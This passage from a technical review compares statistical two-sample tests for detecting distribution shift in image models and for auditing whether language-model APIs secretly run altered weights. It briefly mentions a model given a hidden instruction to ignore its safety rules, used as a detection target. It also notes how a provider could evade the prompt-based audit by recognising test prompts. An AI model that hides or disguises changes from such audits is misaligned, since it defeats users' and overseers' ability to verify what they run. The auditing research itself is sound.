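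They also tried two other ways to combine the evidence. The harmonic mean of the p-values, which suits dependent tests better, did worse than Fisher's method in nine of ten cases on single images. Density of states estimation (DoSE) fits a smooth density to each statistic and adds the log-densities. On pairs, it beat Fisher's method in six of 15 cases, but by less than 0.01 each time. With the RMSProp Glow on digits, it scored only 0.72, compared with 0.92 for Fisher's method.

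### KS tests on a flow's latent vectors

Jiang and colleagues kept the KS test but applied it to a flow's latent vectors, which contain more information than the log-likelihoods. Their method:

1. maps the batch and the training images to latent vectors;
2. projects the vectors onto a random direction, which turns each image into one number;
3. computes the KS statistic between the batch's numbers and those of the training images;
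4. repeats this for 50 directions and averages the statistics.

Projecting data onto random directions can reveal a change in correlation that no single coordinate shows. Suppose two coordinates each have variance one, but their correlation rises from zero to 0.8. Each coordinate looks the same, but the variance along the diagonal direction $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$ falls from 1 to 0.2. In theory, under mild conditions, almost any single direction separates two different distributions given enough data.

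The table gives AUROC for batches of five, using a flow called RealNVP. The last row averages all 17 pairs of datasets in the experiment.

| Trained on | Shifted data | Typicality | Average latent vector | KS on projections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.77 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.89 | 0.29 | 0.83 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| CIFAR-100 | CelebA | 0.42 | 0.83 | 0.74 |
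| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Average of 17 | | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.87 |

Typicality won on nine of the 17 pairs and the KS method on seven, with one tie. But the KS method had no complete failures. Its lowest AUROC was 0.59, while typicality's was 0.42.

The column for the average latent vector comes from KLOD, which measures how far the batch's latent vectors are from a standard Gaussian. Jiang and colleagues couldn't compute its covariance term with small batches, so they used only the squared length of the average latent vector. This is equivalent to the earlier score test on the mean of a standard Gaussian, applied to latent vectors instead of images. Like the score statistic, it did better than typicality on digits and worse on house numbers. Its AUROC of 0.29 on house numbers means that their batches usually had an average latent vector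 closer to zero than batches of ordinary photographs did, so a test that flags only large values uses the wrong tail.

In the 2019 comparison, Nalisnick and colleagues found that a Glow trained on CelebA portraits gave CIFAR images more typical likelihoods than it gave new portraits. Jiang and colleagues later found the same effect with their own Glow on CIFAR-10, where the typicality test had an AUROC of 0.26 with five images and 0.14 with ten. The KS method, applied to the same model's latent vectors, reached 0.84 and 0.94, so those vectors contained evidence of the shift that the likelihoods lacked.

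Comparing the batch with training images was essential with Glow. Jiang and colleagues also tried comparing the projections with the standard Gaussian. For a Glow trained on FashionMNIST and tested on batches of five digits, the Gaussian version had an AUROC of 0.19, compared with 0.98 for the version that uses training images. Goodness-of-fit tests are known to have this problem when the model is imperfect.

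The comparison with typicality is somewhat unfair. Jiang and colleagues trained each model for as long as worked best for their own two-sample test, and they note that the competing methods are more sensitive to training time. They trained their CIFAR-10 Glow model for only two passes through the data. They also didn't run a KS test on log-likelihoods, so their results don't show whether the 2019 version of that test would have done better or worse than typicality.

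The CelebA figures need particular care because the portraits have to be shrunk to the size of CIFAR images. Bergamin and colleagues found that the resizing method affects how sharp the portraits look and how easily a test detects them. Published results for this pair differ widely, and differences in resizing, rather than in the tests, may explain part of the variation.

### How much the generative model contributes

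The KS method also works on raw pixels, so running it without the flow can show whether the flow helps. The table gives the AUROC values that Jiang and colleagues report for batches of ten. Each column heading names the training data first and the shifted data second.

| KS test applied to | FashionMNIST, MNIST | CIFAR-10, SVHN | CIFAR-10, CelebA | SVHN, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.62 |
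| RealNVP latent vectors | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Glow latent vectors | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The flow made a large difference only in the last column. With ten images, a test can distinguish clothing from digits without a generative model, so this pair is a poor benchmark for methods that use one.

A better generative model doesn't always give a better test. Jiang and colleagues trained a small and a larger Glow on CIFAR-10. The larger one generated much more realistic images, but the KS method detected house numbers slightly better with the small one (0.99 compared with 0.95).

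Zhang and colleagues explain how this could happen without any accident of training. Suppose the training data has true density $p$, the shifted data has true density $q$, and the two overlap. A deliberately wrong model could have density proportional to $p(x)/q(x)$. Rejecting images with low density under this model is the same as a likelihood-ratio test of $p$ against $q$, which is the most powerful test for a known shift. A perfect model of $p$ would usually do worse. The construction requires knowing $q$, so it isn't a practical method, but it shows that a more accurate model isn't necessarily better at detecting shift.

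### What any ranking depends on

Zhang and colleagues had already proved that practically every test on single data points is no better than chance against some shift, which limits what such comparisons can establish. Combining several statistics doesn't avoid the problem, because the combination is itself a statistic.

This result covers tests on single points and doesn't transfer fully to batches. MMD with a characteristic kernel, for instance, eventually detects any fixed shift as the batch grows. But a similar limit applies at any fixed batch size. Suppose a shift replaces only a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the images. A batch of $M$ then contains no replaced image with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^M$, so the power of any test can exceed its false-alarm rate by at most

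$$1 - (1-\varepsilon)^M.$$

With 25 images and one replacement in a thousand, that is 2.5 percentage points, whatever the test computes.

An average over benchmark shifts therefore depends on the choice of shifts. In the RealNVP experiment, the KS method led typicality by 0.02 on average. Without the four shifts for the model trained on SVHN, all of which typicality detected perfectly, the lead would grow to 0.05. Zhang and colleagues argue that comparing statistics is useful only after researchers have specified which shifts matter. For example, an operator who expects blurred or noisy images learns little from a ranking based on images of house numbers.

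### KS and kernel tests on other features

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, used a wider set of shifts, including noise, rotated images, missing classes and adversarial changes designed to fool a classifier. They didn't use likelihoods. Instead, they reduced each MNIST or CIFAR-10 image to a short list of features and applied one of two tests at level 0.05:

- a separate KS test on each of the $K$ features, which rejects if any p-value is below $0.05/K$ (the Bonferroni correction);
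- MMD with a Gaussian kernel, using the median heuristic for its scale and a permutation test for its threshold.

The table gives the share of shifts that each test detected, for three of the feature sets and several sample sizes.

| Features | Test | 10 images | 50 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | KS | 0.03 | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.54 |
| | MMD | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.55 |
| Untrained autoencoder | KS | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.56 |
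| | MMD | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Classifier's class probabilities | KS | 0.19 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.70 |
| | MMD | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

MMD did better on the output of an untrained autoencoder, a network with random weights that compresses each image, here to 32 numbers. The KS tests did better on the class probabilities, so neither test was best for all features. With ten images, the best combination of test and features detected only a fifth of the shifts. The KS tests on raw pixels detected almost none at that size, probably because the correction divides the significance level by the number of pixels, which is in the hundreds or thousands.

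These rates are much lower than those in the 2019 comparison because many of the shifts were slight or affected only some of the images. With 50 images and the best features for each test, the KS tests detected 61% of shifts that affected every image and 24% of those that affected a tenth of the images. MMD detected 44% and 21%. Nalisnick and colleagues shifted every image in a batch, so their high detection rates would probably not carry over to mixed batches.

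Rabanser and colleagues' tests also detected an unintended shift between MNIST's standard training and test sets. The handwritten sixes lean slightly further right in the training set. A difference this small wouldn't matter for a batch of ten, but it is another reason to take the reference sample from held-out data that resembles what the system will receive.

Rabanser and colleagues ran the KS tests on up to 10,000 images but the kernel test (MMD) on only up to 1,000, because the number of kernel values it must compute grows with the square of the sample size.

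The same trade-off matters in particle physics, where researchers need to check whether a fast generative model reproduces the output of a slow simulation. In *Refereeing the Referees*, Grossi, Letizia and Torre (2024) compared tests on Gaussian distributions and mixtures in 5, 20 and 100 dimensions, and on simulated jets, which are sprays of particles from a collision. They distorted the data by controlled amounts to find the smallest distortion each test could detect.

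Grossi and colleagues' one-dimensional tests included the average KS statistic over all coordinates and the average over random directions, much like the method of Jiang and colleagues but without a flow. For MMD they used a polynomial kernel of degree four, which compares averages of products of up to four coordinates. They conclude that the one-dimensional tests were about as sensitive as MMD and required much less computation.

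The saving comes from replacing pairwise comparisons with sorting. For two samples of 10,000 points in 100 dimensions, MMD needs roughly 20 billion multiplications. Projecting both samples onto 100 directions takes about 200 million, and sorting the results adds little. With 25 images, the saving hardly matters because running the generative model takes most of the time.

### Improved kernel tests

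Standard MMD isn't the best that kernel methods can do. Some newer versions choose the kernel from the data, and others combine several kernels. A third approach divides out the natural variation of the features before measuring the distance between their averages:

$$\left\|(\bar\Sigma + \gamma I)^{-1/2}(m_P - m_Q)\right\|^2.$$

Here $m_P$ and $m_Q$ are the average features of the two distributions, $\bar\Sigma$ is their pooled covariance, and the small constant $\gamma$ keeps the inverse stable. If the features are parameter scores, this closely resembles the original Fisher kernel, because the Fisher information matrix is the covariance of the scores under the model. So later kernel researchers deliberately add the weighting that Nalisnick and colleagues dropped.

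Santoro and Panaretos (2025), in *Likelihood Ratio Tests by Kernel Gaussian Embedding*, compare the covariances of the features as well as their averages. They represent each sample by a Gaussian in the kernel's feature space, with the sample's average and covariance, and measure the relative entropy between the two Gaussians. With a suitable kernel and unlimited data, this quantity is zero if the distributions are the same and infinite otherwise. In practice, they add a regularizing constant and set the threshold by permutation.

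Comparing covariances can reveal a change in spread even when the average features stay the same. Santoro and Panaretos report large gains in power over existing methods on synthetic and real data, especially for subtle differences and in high dimensions.

Those gains may not extend to very small batches. A batch of ten images varies in at most ten directions of the feature space, which is few when there are hundreds or millions of features. The theoretical guarantee also doesn't cover Fisher kernels in general, because they usually aren't characteristic.

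## How do the same kinds of test compare on text from language models?

With text, testers usually want to know whether the model, rather than the data, has changed. A kernel test that compares only the words can detect many of these changes. Tests that also use a model's probabilities often detect more with the same number of requests. However, a Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test on those probabilities did poorly on small changes because it mixed responses to different prompts.

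### When the model may have changed

Many people use language models through an application programming interface (API), which takes a prompt and returns text. They can't see which weights the provider runs, even for an open model such as Meta's Llama. The provider may have stored the weights at lower precision to save money (quantization), trained the model further (fine-tuning), or added a watermark, which is a hidden statistical pattern in the choice of words. All three alter the probabilities of the model's responses.

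Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin treat this as a two-sample problem in *Model Equality Testing*. The tester sends the same prompts to the API and to a trusted copy of the model, then uses the API's responses as the batch and the copy's responses as the reference sample. The null hypothesis is that $P(y\mid x) = Q(y\mid x)$ for every prompt $x$ the tester sends, where $P(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the trusted copy answers $x$ with text $y$ and $Q(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the API does.

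The trusted copy of the language model is itself the reference distribution, unlike an image model, so the tester can generate as many in-distribution responses as needed without holding out data.

Text is difficult to test because there are so many possible responses. Language models generate text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and Llama 3 selects each one from about 128,000. With 25 prompts and responses of 50 tokens, there are about $10^{256}$ possible prompt-response pairs. Two samples of a few hundred responses may have no responses in common.

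### A kernel that counts matching tokens

Gao and colleagues use maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) with a kernel based on the Hamming distance, which is the number of positions at which two sequences differ. The kernel counts the positions at which they agree:

$$k(y,y') = \sum_{i=1}^{L} \mathbf 1\{y_i = y'_i\},$$

where $L$ is the maximum length and padding fills out shorter responses. Responses to different prompts have a similarity of zero. The kernel needs only the text, so it works without likelihoods or gradients.

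Suppose the trusted copy returns "the cat sat" and "the dog sat" for a prompt, and the API returns "the cat ran" and "a cat ran". The two reference responses agree at two positions, and so do the two API responses. The four pairs of one reference and one API response agree at 2, 1, 1 and 0 positions, an average of 1. The unbiased estimate of the squared MMD is therefore $2 + 2 - 2\times1 = 2$.

The Hamming kernel's features record which token appears at each position, so MMD with this kernel compares only how often each token appears there. If one model writes "black cat" half the time and "white dog" the other half, while another writes "black dog" and "white cat" equally often, the token frequencies at both positions are the same. The MMD is therefore zero, and the test can't detect the difference with any number of responses. Like the linear kernel, the Hamming kernel isn't characteristic.

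A characteristic alternative is to count two responses as similar only if they match exactly, but a small sample may contain no exact matches. On prompts from Wikipedia, the exact-match test detected watermarking and quantization in only 4% to 5% of runs at level 0.05, no better than chance, while the Hamming test detected them in 79% to 100%. On programming tasks, where responses are more likely to repeat, the exact-match test detected 4-bit quantization in 77% of runs.

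An exact-match kernel is more practical when a model has few possible outputs. *AgentProv* (2026) uses one to compare which tools a language model chooses from a short list.

### How much the string kernel detects

In their main experiments, Gao and colleagues asked models to continue 25 short Wikipedia passages in five languages. They collected 250 responses of up to 50 tokens from each version of a model, an average of ten per prompt. The reference models used 32-bit weights, and the altered versions used 16, 8 or 4 bits or added a watermark. At level 0.05, the Hamming test had a median power of 77.4%.

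The median hides large differences between models. The table gives the test's power for each change, with the false-alarm rate in the last column:

| Model | Watermark | 4-bit | 8-bit | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.05 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Llama-3 70B | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 0.54 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.06 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.72 | 0.89 | 0.30 | 0.04 |
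| OLMo 7B | 0.47 | 0.99 | 0.36 | 0.06 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0.43 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.24 | 0.06 |

The prompts affected the results as much as the model did. In one comparison, the test detected 8-bit quantization in every run with French or Spanish passages but in only 11% of runs with English ones.

The Hamming test was weak against 16-bit versions. It improved only slowly as the samples grew, while other two-sample tests eventually detected these versions every time. This suggests that the 16-bit and 32-bit versions differ mainly in ways that the frequencies at each position don't show.

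Fine-tuning was easier to detect. After a Llama model was trained for 42 steps on programming data, the test detected the change in its continuations of Wikipedia passages more than half the time.

APIs often return characters instead of tokens, which makes changes harder to detect. For Llama-3 8B, comparing characters reduced the test's power from 93% to 38% for 4-bit quantization and from 79% to 30% for 8-bit. With five times as many responses, power rose to 100% and 96%. Gao and colleagues attribute the loss to the larger number of possible texts. It may also occur partly because one extra letter near the start shifts every later character to a different position.

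### Testing commercial APIs

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints, each one provider's version of one of four Llama models. They accepted either 32-bit or 16-bit weights as correct, so a test rejected an endpoint only if its responses differed significantly from those of both at the 0.01 level. They repeated each test on ten samples and flagged an endpoint if at least half of the tests rejected it. They flagged 11 of the 31 endpoints, and each test cost less than a dollar.

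False alarms are an unlikely explanation, since the same procedure rejected unmodified models in at most 6% of tests. Some differences were also large. Measured by MMD, one provider's Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was.

The other 20 endpoints may still have been running altered models. The procedure never rejected the researchers' own 8-bit version of Llama-3 8B, and it rejected a watermarked version only 12% of the time. One provider that had disclosed using quantization passed the test for all four models.

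### Ranking responses to the same prompt

*You've Changed* (2025) has the closest equivalent of the earlier KS test on log-likelihoods. It uses GPT-2, an older and smaller language model, to compute each text's log-perplexity, the average negative log-likelihood per token. A KS test then compares the values for two collections of text. The test correctly distinguished mixtures of text from two OpenAI models, except in two cases where only 1% of the texts came from the other model.

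Combining scores from different prompts can hide a small change in the model, because the scores also vary with the prompt. For example, the answer to an arithmetic question is more predictable than the opening of a story.

Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, avoid this by comparing each response only with responses to the same prompt. For each of $M$ prompts, the tester:

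1. gets one response from the API and $K$ responses from the trusted copy;
2. uses the trusted copy to give every response a numerical score;
3. finds the share of the $K$ reference scores that are below the API response's score, breaking ties at random.

That share is the response's rank, $r$. If the API runs the same model, its response is equally likely to fall anywhere among the reference responses, so $r$ is approximately uniform between 0 and 1. This holds for every prompt, whether its scores are typically high or low, so the tester can combine ranks across prompts.

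The Cramér-von Mises statistic measures how far the ranks are from uniform. With the ranks sorted from smallest to largest, it is

$$\omega^2 = \frac{1}{12M} + \sum_{i=1}^{M}\left(\frac{2i-1}{2M} - r_{(i)}\right)^2.$$

For four prompts, the evenly spaced values are 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. Ranks of 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 are close to these and give $\omega^2 = 0.02$. Ranks of 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95 give 0.61, above the critical value of roughly 0.45 for level 0.05. Unlike the KS statistic, $\omega^2$ sums squared gaps across the whole range.

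Suppose the standard deviation of average scores across prompts is five times that of scores within a prompt, and a change in the model raises every score by one within-prompt standard deviation. If the scores are normal, the largest gap between the cumulative distributions before and after the change, pooled over prompts, is only about 0.08. A KS test on 100 responses at level 0.05 needs a gap of about 0.14, so it would usually miss the change. The distribution of ranks within each prompt would differ from uniform by up to 0.38.

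The rank test has a blind spot beyond the one shared by every test on a single score. If a change moved the ranks into the lower half for half of the prompts and into the upper half for the rest, spreading them evenly within each half, the test would miss it because the combined ranks would still look uniform.

### Why the score is a log-rank

Zhu and colleagues score a response by the average log-rank of its tokens. At each position, the trusted copy ranks all possible next tokens from most to least probable, so the most probable token has a log-rank of $\log 1 = 0$ and the tenth has $\log 10 \approx 2.3$. The score therefore measures how often, and how far, a response departs from the copy's most probable tokens.

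They chose log-rank over log-likelihood because it worked better in trials, not for a theoretical reason. In each of 500 trials, they took ten prompts and 50 responses per prompt from each of two models, and measured how well each of five scores separated the two models' responses. Log-rank gave the AUROC values furthest from 0.5. They reused the prompt collection and some of the models in their main experiments, so this choice may slightly favour their test.

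### The rank test against MMD and KS

Zhu and colleagues allowed each test 100 requests to the API. They varied the share of requests that an altered model answered from zero to one, measured the power at level 0.05, and averaged it over that range. A test that rejects only at its nominal false-alarm rate would score 0.05. The table gives the results for quantized models on ordinary user prompts:

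| Altered model | Rank test | MMD, Hamming kernel | KS test on log-ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 9B, 4-bit | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| Gemma-2 9B, 8-bit | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Llama-3.2 3B, 4-bit | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.47 |
| Llama-3.2 3B, 8-bit | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| Mistral 7B, 4-bit | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Mistral 7B, 8-bit | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

The rank test did best on all three 4-bit models, and no test worked well on the 8-bit ones. Zhu and colleagues also ran the tests on programming and mathematics prompts. They write that the rank test did best in seven of eight comparisons, excluding the 8-bit Gemma and Mistral models, which no test could detect reliably, but their table shows six.

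The other two tests switched order when the changes were larger. When the model had a hidden instruction to ignore its safety rules, the rank test scored 0.86 to 0.90, the KS test 0.85 to 0.87 and MMD 0.75 to 0.82.

The comparison probably understated how well MMD can perform. The rank and KS tests used 100 prompts with one API response each, while MMD used ten prompts with ten responses each. Zhu and colleagues report no other allocation for MMD. Gao and colleagues had used 25 prompts with ten responses each, and found that power increased with the number of prompts when responses per prompt stayed at ten. MMD needs at least two API responses to a prompt to measure how similar they are, but 50 prompts with two responses each would also have totalled 100 responses.

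The KS test used the same prompts and scores as the rank test but combined the scores across prompts. Applying it to the within-prompt ranks would have shown how much of the rank test's advantage came from the ranking and how much from the Cramér-von Mises statistic.

The tests also had different false-alarm rates. Zhu and colleagues compared each model with the same model on another type of graphics processor. The rank test rejected 6% to 9% of the time, MMD 8% to 14%, and the KS test less than 1%. Some rejections may reflect real differences, since processors can round numbers differently. Still, if the false-alarm rates were equal, the KS test would probably look better and MMD worse.

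The KS test's low rate is expected when prompts are combined. The KS formula assumes that the two samples are independent, but here both contain the same prompts, so their score distributions are more alike than those of independent samples.

MMD with the Hamming kernel is sensitive to how texts are aligned. It rejected one commercial provider's version of Mistral every time, while the rank test rejected it 19% of the time. The cause was a missing space at the start of each response, which moved every character by one position. After Zhu and colleagues restored the space, MMD's rejection rate fell to 21%. The original rejections were correct because the text did differ, but they gave little information about the model's weights.

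*DiFR* (2025) notes that MMD needs only samples from both models, while the rank test needs the trusted copy's probabilities. The rank test therefore works only for models whose weights the tester can run.

### Tests on returned log-probabilities

Some APIs return the log-probabilities of the most likely next tokens along with the text. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) found in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* that 23% of the endpoints they could reach through the OpenRouter service returned them.

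These log-probabilities vary slightly even when the model hasn't changed, because other users' requests and differences in hardware affect the calculation. The test therefore sends the prompt "x" several times, requesting one output token each time. It averages the log-probability of each possible token, does the same for requests from another time, and computes the mean absolute difference between the two lists of averages. A permutation test gives the p-value. Like MMD with a linear kernel, this compares two mean vectors, but it uses absolute differences instead of squared ones.

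Chauvin and colleagues created 58 altered versions of each of five models by fine-tuning them, removing some weights or adding noise. With ten samples per prompt, their log-probability test had an average AUROC of 0.92, compared with 0.67 for MMD with the Hamming kernel. MMD used 25 prompts, its original allocation. At GPT-4.1 prices, testing every hour would cost $0.14 a year with log-probabilities and $146 a year with MMD.

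The large gap makes sense because a response shows only the tokens the model sampled, while the log-probabilities show part of the distribution it sampled from. But testing only the first token can miss changes that affect only later ones, such as a setting that makes responses shorter.

Chauvin and colleagues also monitored 189 endpoints hourly for more than four months and flagged 37 suspected changes. No provider confirmed any of the changes they asked about, so the share of false alarms is unknown.

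### Choosing the prompts

Someone testing a language model can choose prompts that make a change easier to detect, whereas an image detector has to work with whatever images arrive. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) look for prompts where two tokens are almost tied as the most likely first token.

They send these prompts at the lowest available temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. With two leading tokens, the probability of the first is $1/(1+e^{-\Delta/\tau})$, where $\Delta$ is its lead over the second before the temperature $\tau$ is applied. If a small change in the weights raises the lead from 0 to 0.01, the probability rises from 50% to only 50.2% at temperature 1, but to 99.995% at temperature 0.001. If the lead was already 1, the same small change doesn't alter the low-temperature output.

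The tester finds suitable prompts by sending random inputs three times each and keeping those whose first output token varies. The method needs only the returned text. It performed comparably to tests that use log-probabilities and cost about one-thirtieth as much as earlier text-only methods. A provider could evade the test if it can recognise the specially chosen prompts and answer them with the original model.

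The theory behind this method also connects it to the Fisher kernel. Suppose a small change moves the model's parameters a distance $\varepsilon$ in the direction $h$. For $n$ first tokens generated from one prompt, the power of the best possible test is approximately

$$\Phi\!\left(\varepsilon\sqrt{n\,h^\top I(\theta)\,h} - z\right),$$

where $z$ is 1.645 at level 0.05 and $I(\theta)$ is the Fisher information matrix for that prompt's first token. A near-tie makes $h^\top I(\theta)\,h$ very large at low temperature.

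None of these tests uses gradients, although anyone with the trusted copy's weights could compute them. Rao's score test suits this problem better than it suits images, because the parameter score of the trusted copy's own responses has an expected value of zero, regardless of how well the model was trained. The obstacle is the size of the gradients. For a model with eight billion parameters, each one takes 32 gigabytes at four bytes per number.
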